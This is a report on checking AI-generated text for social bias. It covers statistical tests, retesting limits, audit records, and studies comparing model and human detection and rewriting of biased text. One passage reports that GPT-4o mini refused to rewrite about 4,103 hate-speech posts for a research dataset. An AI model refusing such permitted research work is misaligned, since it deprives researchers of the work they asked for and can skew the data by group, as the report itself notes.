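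As with the baseline, the team should report the signed gap for each group and each combination of groups. Two genders and four racial groups make eight combinations and 28 possible comparisons, so the team needs a stricter significance threshold to avoid chance findings. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by 28 raises the number of letters needed to detect a 4-point gap from about 390 per combination to about 790, or 6,300 in all. A team that can't evaluate that many letters can choose a few main comparisons in advance and publish the others with their wide margins of error.

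For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a letter mentions leadership, McNemar's test uses only the matched pairs in which the two letters differ. In an invented set of 1,000 pairs, leadership is missing only from the woman's letter in 60 pairs and only from the man's in 30. The test statistic is (60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this test on models' decisions about jobs, loans and university places. They tested each possible bias on 766 to 2,500 inputs, and most of the biases they found in hiring were 3 to 5 percentage points.

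Not every difference within a pair comes from the group, because models also react to harmless changes in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing a patient's gender altered a model's answers to 14.9% of medical questions, while paraphrasing one sentence altered 14.1%. They recommend comparing each group change with a paraphrase that alters about as many words. The direction of the differences also matters, because counting only changed answers can make a bias look negligible. When they made biographies female, another model rarely changed its choice between "professor" and "nurse", but its preference shifted steadily away from "professor".

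### What to do after a failure

The right response depends on what failed. If a single text is biased, the team can reject it or have one person edit it and another read the new version.

When a sample fails, NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives the usual remedy as inspecting every item in the batch and replacing the bad ones. NIST's calculation assumes the batch is then perfect. But reviewers who catch 60% of biased texts would leave 40% of them in the batch, so the team needs to draw another sample before release.

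If failures are common, regenerating the texts with a new prompt or model may take less work than repairing them. Regeneration is also the main remedy for set-level bias, where no single letter may need correcting. But a team that keeps regenerating and retesting will eventually pass by luck. A pipeline that fails on 1% of texts has a 5% chance of passing the 300-text test on a single attempt, and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The team should limit the number of attempts in advance and report them all. Arcuschin and colleagues checked their results in stages and used much stricter thresholds for the early ones.

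Changing the target is legitimate if the original was wrong, for example if it required an equal split in medical teaching cases when students needed to see the real prevalence of a disease. The team should record the reason, keep the failed result and test the new target on new texts. Otherwise it could make any output pass by changing the target to match.

An approval applies only to the pipeline that the team tested, so a new model version needs a new test. Between tests, smaller samples can reveal a large rise in failures. NIST's *Sample sizes required* calculates that detecting a rise from 10% to 20% requires 112 items, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the rise.

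### Records that an outsider can check

Records can reveal problems in the data, as Song found by auditing all 900 review sessions before the analysis. In one run, 92% of the error descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Nobody could confirm that the descriptions came from the model, so Song excluded the run. Another 14 sessions had crashed or produced unreadable output but appeared in the data as reviews that had found nothing.

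In a bias pipeline, the same mistake would turn every failed detector call into a "no bias found". Song also had no raw output for some of the sessions and no record of which model version had actually answered, and those gaps are impossible to fill later. An outsider who wants to verify a team's result would need at least these records:

| Record | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every draft, rewrite and final text, with its prompt | Whether the gaps and failure counts are correct |
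| Model versions, settings and raw outputs, including failed calls | Whether a model really examined each text |
| The target, sample size and main comparisons, dated before the test | Whether the team changed the rules after seeing the results |
| How the team drew the sample, and which texts it excluded | Whether the sample was random |
| Each reviewer's first verdict and results on planted texts | Whether the assumed catch rate is realistic |
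| All failed batches and repeated tests | How many attempts it took to pass |

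## What tests of whole pipelines found

A search of papers published since 2025 on generated job advertisements found no test that compared all four conditions: unedited text, model rewriting alone, human review alone, and both together. The search did not cover letters, teaching cases or exam questions, so such tests may exist for those. The closest evidence comes from studies that compared two or three of the conditions, most of which started with text written by people.

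### When people and a model judge the same rewrites

The crime-news study by Kuo and colleagues is a large test of this kind. Its more than 30,000 articles came from The Daily Beast, CNN, Newsweek, The Washington Times and Fox News and date from 2013 to 2023. These are the results for all six detectors:

| Detector | Matched the raters' majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 0.721 |
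| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92.3% | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5% | 0.664 |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 0.641 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.4% | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.0% | 0.535 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash agreed with people better than the larger models in their families did. This ranking may partly reflect how persuasive each model's reasons were, because of anchoring. The researchers also report an F2 score, which normally penalises missed cases more than false alarms. The six F2 scores equal the six accuracies to three decimal places, probably because the F2 scores are averaged over all labels, so they add no information about missed bias.

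The researchers then had GPT-4o mini rewrite flagged paragraphs. All three of their prompts told it to keep the facts, but they differed in how much it should remove:

1. The first prompt asked for neutral descriptions and no emotional language that reinforces racial stereotypes.
2. The second also asked the model to paraphrase biased quotations and headlines.
3. The third also told it to avoid references to race, ethnicity or religion when describing negative actions, and to play down motives that involve bias.

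Five raters per paragraph and GPT-4o mini itself then judged the new versions. These are the shares that they considered free of bias:

| Prompt | Moderately biased before: people | Model | Extremely biased before: people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.2% | 84.4% | 32.1% | 74.4% |
| Second | 55.4% | 84.8% | 44.2% | 72.0% |
| Third | 56.4% | 90.0% | 44.8% | 86.4% |

If the third prompt rewrote 1,000 extremely biased paragraphs, at these rates the model would approve 864 of the rewrites and people would approve 448. Even if the model approved every rewrite that people did, people would not approve 416 of the model's 864, or 48%. That share could reach 64% (552 of 864) if people approved every rewrite the model rejected.

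This calculation works only if both percentages describe the same paragraphs. They probably do, since people and the model judged the same rewrites, but Kuo and colleagues don't give the number of paragraphs or say whose first rating made a paragraph "extreme". The model's six percentages are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 paragraphs in each group. Some of the people's percentages don't fit that number, such as 32.1%, which would be 80.25 paragraphs.

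The human figures may count individual ratings instead of majority verdicts. If so, the 48% minimum still holds as a share of ratings, so raters still found some bias in at least 48% of their ratings of paragraphs the model approved. If people and the model started from different sets of "extreme" paragraphs, the 41.6-point difference is only an estimate.

GPT-4o mini was judging its own rewrites, so it may have overlooked the same problems twice. A different model might have agreed with the human raters more often. The raters may also have been wrong, such as by seeing bias in a neutral paragraph because it was about race and crime. Including paragraphs that were fair from the start would have shown how often this happened.

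People's approval rate and the model's also responded differently to changes in the prompt. For extremely biased paragraphs, switching from the first prompt to the second raised people's approval rate by 12.1 points but lowered the model's by 2.4. Switching from the second to the third raised people's rate by only 0.6 points and the model's by 14.4. A team that relied on the model's ratings would choose the third prompt, although its extra rules barely raised people's approval rate.

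Those extra rules can remove facts. In one of the prompt's examples, the model should write "The individual made inappropriate comments" instead of reporting that someone used racial slurs against a group. In a report on a hate crime, the slur may be the main evidence of the motive. The example contradicts the prompt's instruction to keep all factual information.

The raters compared the meaning of each rewrite with the original on a scale from −2 to 2. They thought the second of the three prompts preserved meaning best, but the differences were small, with averages of 0.63, 0.71 and 0.64. Similarity between embeddings fell from 0.87 for the first prompt to 0.84 for the second and 0.80 for the third. Neither measure shows whether a rewrite lost a quotation or a motive.

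The losses could be greatest in reporting on racism. In 2014, the year of the Ferguson protests after the death of Michael Brown, the detector flagged 7.7% of paragraphs about crime in Missouri, up from 1.6% in 2013. Because the detector treats biased quotations as bias, part of this rise may come from articles that quoted racist remarks to report on them.

Both people and the model gave the rewritten paragraphs significantly lower bias scores on average, whichever prompt was used. Some of that drop might have happened without rewriting, because the detector had picked out paragraphs with high scores. It picked a few of them by mistake, and rating the unchanged paragraphs a second time would have corrected some of these mistakes. The study didn't include this control. Its raters also only gave scores, so it can't show what a reviewer would add.

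### When a model corrects stories that a model wrote

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) provides more direct evidence because GPT-4o both wrote and corrected the stories. Ableist language treats disabled people as inferior, often through pity or through praise for ordinary tasks. In one story, a blind woman called Emily makes coffee, and the narrator presents this as proof of her determination.

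GPT-4o wrote one short story for each of seven groups, such as autistic people and people with reduced mobility. Three members of the group read each draft, and the researchers kept generating new drafts until at least two of the three readers found the story ableist. This ensured that every story had something to correct, but without any fair stories, the test could not measure how often the model changes text needlessly.

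Smith and colleagues then recruited 110 disabled annotators with a university degree and some training in disability or diversity. Each read a story about their own group, marked ableist phrases, explained the problem and rewrote the sentences. They produced 210 annotations of sentences and 66 of whole stories.

Agreement among the annotators was low. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.175 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.396 for the story about intellectual or learning disabilities. In two of the seven groups, at least two of the three pilot readers had found the story as a whole ableist, but no more than half of the annotators did. Three readers are evidently too few to represent a group, even when all three belong to it.

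To compare people with the model, the researchers merged the annotations into one human version per story, including any phrase that at least two annotators had marked for a similar reason. With 15 to 18 annotators per story, this threshold is low. If each of 16 annotators independently had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of objecting to a harmless phrase, at least two would object 49% of the time, though they would also need similar reasons for the phrase to be included.

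GPT-4o helped produce the human version by drafting summaries of the annotators' explanations and corrections. The researchers then compared each draft with the original responses line by line, restored the annotators' wording and removed unsupported claims. They chose this method to limit their own influence on the result, but it may have made the human version more like the model's.

The researchers asked GPT-4o to highlight "every single phrase or concept that is explicitly or subtly ableist", explain each one and suggest a correction. They settled on this prompt after earlier attempts gave inconsistent and overly critical answers, whereas the annotators worked with one set of instructions.

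A second group of disabled people judged both versions in random order, believing that an AI had produced both. The paper gives their number as 106, 108 and 110 in different places, and the published percentages fit 107. On average, the judges agreed with 72.3% of the identifications, explanations and corrections in each version. People and the model did not differ significantly on any of the three steps, although the model scored slightly higher on corrections in six of the seven groups and people scored slightly higher on identifications in six.

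When asked which version they preferred, 47 of the 107 judges (43.9%) chose the AI's, 25 (23.4%) chose the human one and 35 (32.7%) had no preference. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 47 to 25 only about 1% of the time. Many judges praised the AI's version as clear, consistent and easy to read. They found the human version more grounded in experience but also wordy, and some noticed corrections that didn't match the explanations.

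A merged document is likely to have these faults. The researchers combined the work of many people and included both sides of disagreements, so the judges were comparing one author's work with a group's. Their preference shows that a model's corrections can be acceptable to the people described, but not that GPT-4o edits better than a single skilled disabled editor.

The two versions also changed different things. GPT-4o mostly softened individual words, such as changing an autistic engineer's "exceptional focus and pattern-recognition skills" to "keen focus and problem-solving skills". In the same story, the human version replaced a scene in which impressed colleagues gather around the engineer with one in which she offers to teach them. This gives her a more active role but also changes the plot.

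Some judges thought the model had edited too much. One Deaf participant objected that it had removed a mention of Deafness, which "diminished the story's nuanced portrayal of the character's experience". Several people in the mental health group said that milder wording can hide what someone is going through. Others pointed out that a story may include prejudice on purpose. These comments describe erasure in generated text, although the researchers didn't count how often it occurred.

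The sentence ratings covered only sentences that at least one version had flagged, so they leave out any biased sentences that both versions missed. Nobody reviewed or edited GPT-4o's corrections, so the study compares a model with people but doesn't test model rewriting followed by human review, as happens when Elena's manager checks a rewritten letter.

### When reviewers correct the model's rewrites

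In *MBIAS* (Raza, Raval and Chatrath, 2024), GPT-4 rewrote 8,500 passages from news and social media to remove bias. Twelve volunteers, both experts and students, corrected the rewrites after comparing them with the originals, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The researchers then used the corrected pairs to train MBIAS, a rewriting model based on Mistral 7B.

A GPT-4 model judged the results. "Faithfulness" is the share of claims in the new text that it considered true to the original:

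| Version | Biased | Toxic | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 32.2% | 40.1% | – |
| GPT-4's rewrites after human correction | 17.4% | 14.5% | 77.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, no extra training or review | 18.7% | 21.8% | 77.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no extra training or review | 6.6% | 4.5% | 79.6% |
| MBIAS | 9.5% | 8.7% | 82.5% |

GPT-4's rewrites, which volunteers had corrected, scored worse on every measure than Mistral's unreviewed rewrites. The table doesn't show what effect the corrections had, because it has no scores for GPT-4's drafts before the volunteers changed them. The volunteers may have removed bias from poor drafts, put bias back into good ones or changed very little.

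The judge's scores are also hard to interpret. The judge found bias in only 32.2% of the original passages, although the researchers had collected them as examples of potentially unsafe text. It may have missed subtle bias, or many passages may have been rude without being biased. Training on the corrected pairs seems to have made Mistral more faithful to the original but less effective at removing bias, though all of these differences depend on the same judge.

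The published examples provide clearer evidence about the reviewers. One original sentence says that migrants tend to send most of their earnings home. The reviewers approved "Migrants contribute to economic diversity", which is a claim about a different subject. Another says that women often don't apply for senior positions because they lack confidence as leaders. It became "All genders show varied confidence in leadership roles", which no longer mentions job applications. Raza and colleagues present both rewrites as preserving the original intent.

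Scoring didn't reliably expose such changes either. Three evaluators rated 200 of the trained model's rewrites from 1 to 5. One original insulted the president of the United States by complaining that the country had "a seven-year-old as its President". The model wrote that the country had "a young leader" and added advice to focus on emerging superpowers. The evaluators gave this rewrite an average of 4.3 for keeping the content.

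The trained model also rewrote 430 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about 13 groups. The judge's bias rate fell from 90.5% to 1.5% for statements about people with mental disabilities, but only from 92.6% to 27.7% for those about women. These rates are imprecise because each group had only 33 texts on average, but an overall rate would have hidden a potentially large difference in how much bias remained.

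### When a model replaces the human check

If reviewers miss changes in meaning, a team might want to replace them with a model. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini for three tasks that crowdworkers had done in an earlier project, ParaDetox: rewriting toxic social media messages, checking that the meaning was intact, and checking that no toxicity remained.

To compare the two collections, the researchers trained a small model, BART, on each of them and measured its rewrites automatically:

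| Who made the training data | Non-toxic | Similarity to original | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Yuan and colleagues call the two collections comparable, which is true for removing toxicity, but the model's data led to text that was more fluent and less faithful to the original. GPT-4's corrections of Wikipedia sentences involved a similar trade-off. Losing some of the original may be acceptable for an insult that nobody needs to keep, but less so for a reference letter, which is written for its content.

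The researchers then built a collection called ParaDeHate by applying the method to 11,905 posts that earlier projects had labelled as hate speech. GPT-4o mini at first refused to rewrite 4,103 of them but rewrote 474 of those after a second prompt, which left 8,276 posts in the finished collection.

These numbers add up with no rewrites listed as failing the later checks. Either GPT-4o mini approved all 8,276 of its own rewrites, in which case the checks had no effect, or the researchers counted rejected rewrites among the refusals. The paper's running example suggests that the checks should have rejected some rewrites. The model turns "Don't you have a brain?" into "Could you please consider a different perspective?", which is polite but arguably changes the meaning.

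When the researchers tested the method on the ParaDetox messages, they compared GPT-4o mini's verdicts with the output of other software. Kappa was 0.55 between its verdicts on meaning and a similarity score, and 0.72 between its verdicts on toxicity and a toxicity classifier. Neither comparison involved new human judgments, so people and the model could still disagree as widely as they did about crime news.

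The automatic measure of success was lenient too. The researchers trained BART on ParaDeHate, and the classifier labeled 95% of its rewrites non-toxic. But it also labeled 31% of the original hateful posts non-toxic, so some of the 95% may be rewrites of posts that it would have passed unchanged.

The refusals also removed about 30% of the posts from the collection. If the model refused more often when a post attacked certain groups, a tool trained on the remaining posts would have fewer examples of how to handle attacks on those groups. Counting the refusals by group would show whether this happened.

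### When people reject text instead of rewriting it

The studies described so far aimed to repair each text. People can also discard what a model got wrong, which is practical when the model can easily write more. Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) did this in *FairI Tales* to build INDIC-BIAS, a test of how models treat 85 Indian castes, religions, regional groups and tribes.

Before the model wrote anything, annotators from different parts of India collected stereotypes they knew from experience, and five sociologists removed neutral statements, such as that Sikhs wear turbans. For general bias, sociologists helped choose situations such as hiring or pickpocketing. A team of five wrote 50 sample scenarios for each of three tasks, and GPT-4o used them to produce many more on over 1,800 topics.

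Trained annotators then read every scenario and kept only the suitable ones, about 20,000. The scenarios had to give a model the chance to use stereotypes, so the aim was not to remove them. In one scenario, migrant workers from two communities mock each other. One community is mocked for its attachment to village life and the other for a supposed lack of common sense. The communities must not be identified, so that the tested model has to decide which is which. GPT-4o sometimes revealed which was which or got the topic wrong, and the annotators had to catch these errors.

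This gives reviewers a more specific question than whether a text is biased. They can answer it by looking for an explicit link in the text, which probably makes the check more reliable. A team that reviews exam questions or teaching cases could ask similar questions, such as whether the text mentions a patient's religion when the diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

The main text of the paper describes the errors but gives no rejection rate, and readers can't work it out from the size of the finished collection. If the annotators kept 20,000 of 21,000 scenarios, GPT-4o needed little supervision, but if they started with 40,000, half of its work was unusable. The paper would also need to report the rate for each group, since uneven rejection could leave some groups with fewer or easier scenarios. Nawale and colleagues acknowledge that some faulty scenarios may remain and that the annotators may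 have introduced their own bias.

GPT-4o was also one of the 14 models tested on the finished benchmark. In one task, a model is given two versions of a scenario that differ only in the social group and is asked which is more plausible. The best response is to refuse to choose. For negative scenarios about caste, GPT-4o refused 90% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 7.7%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the scenarios, but Mistral 7B, which wrote none of them, refused 86% of the time.

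### Which comparisons are missing

The studies differ most in what the people did and in which versions the researchers measured:

| Study | Who wrote the original | What the model did | What people did | Versions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | Journalists | Flagged and rewrote | Scored the result | Raw, model alone |
| Smith and colleagues | GPT-4o | Flagged and rewrote | Made separate corrections, judged both versions | Model alone, mostly people alone |
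| Raza and colleagues | Journalists and social media users | Rewrote | Corrected the rewrites | Raw, both steps, other models alone |
| Yuan and colleagues | Social media users | Rewrote and checked | Made the older collection | Model alone, people alone |
| Nawale and colleagues | GPT-4o | Wrote new scenarios | Rejected unsuitable ones | Both steps only |

Combining rows can't fill the gaps, because the results aren't comparable. The approval rate from crime news and the preference from the ableism study come from different texts, judges and questions, so the difference between them would be meaningless. Most of the rewriting models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may leave less bias or preserve more of the original, but we still wouldn't know whether reviewers improve the rewrites.

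The essay experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes closer to a full set of arms, but it tested writing with a model, not reviewing its drafts. The gap in agentic language was 0.032 for students who used the model with the neutral instruction and 0.117 for students who wrote alone. There were so few essays that chance could easily explain the difference, though it is also consistent with the model helping people write more evenly.

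Its other results show why the arms need more than one measure. Under the stereotyping instruction, the essays students wrote with the model had a smaller gap in wording than the model's own essays. But they recommended an occupation that matched the gender stereotype almost as often (71% of essays, compared with 74% for the model alone). Similarly, a reviewer could add the word "confident" to Elena's letter and still recommend her for a support role.

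The stereotyping instruction also changed the model's own essays about women much more than those about men. The agentic share for women fell from 59% with the neutral instruction to 29%, while the share for men went from 61% to 63%. The students' essays about women varied about twice as much as those about men, so some students may have resisted the model's suggestions while others adopted them. A test that used a single reviewer, or averaged over all reviewers, would not show this variation.

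The ableism study would be the easiest to complete because Smith and colleagues have published their stories, prompts and human annotations. Another team could ask disabled editors to review GPT-4o's corrections, and ask other editors to correct the original stories without seeing GPT-4o's versions. New judges could then rate all four versions of each story (the original, GPT-4o's correction, the reviewed correction and the editors' own correction) without knowing which was which. The team would also need to add fair stories, which the original study lacked.
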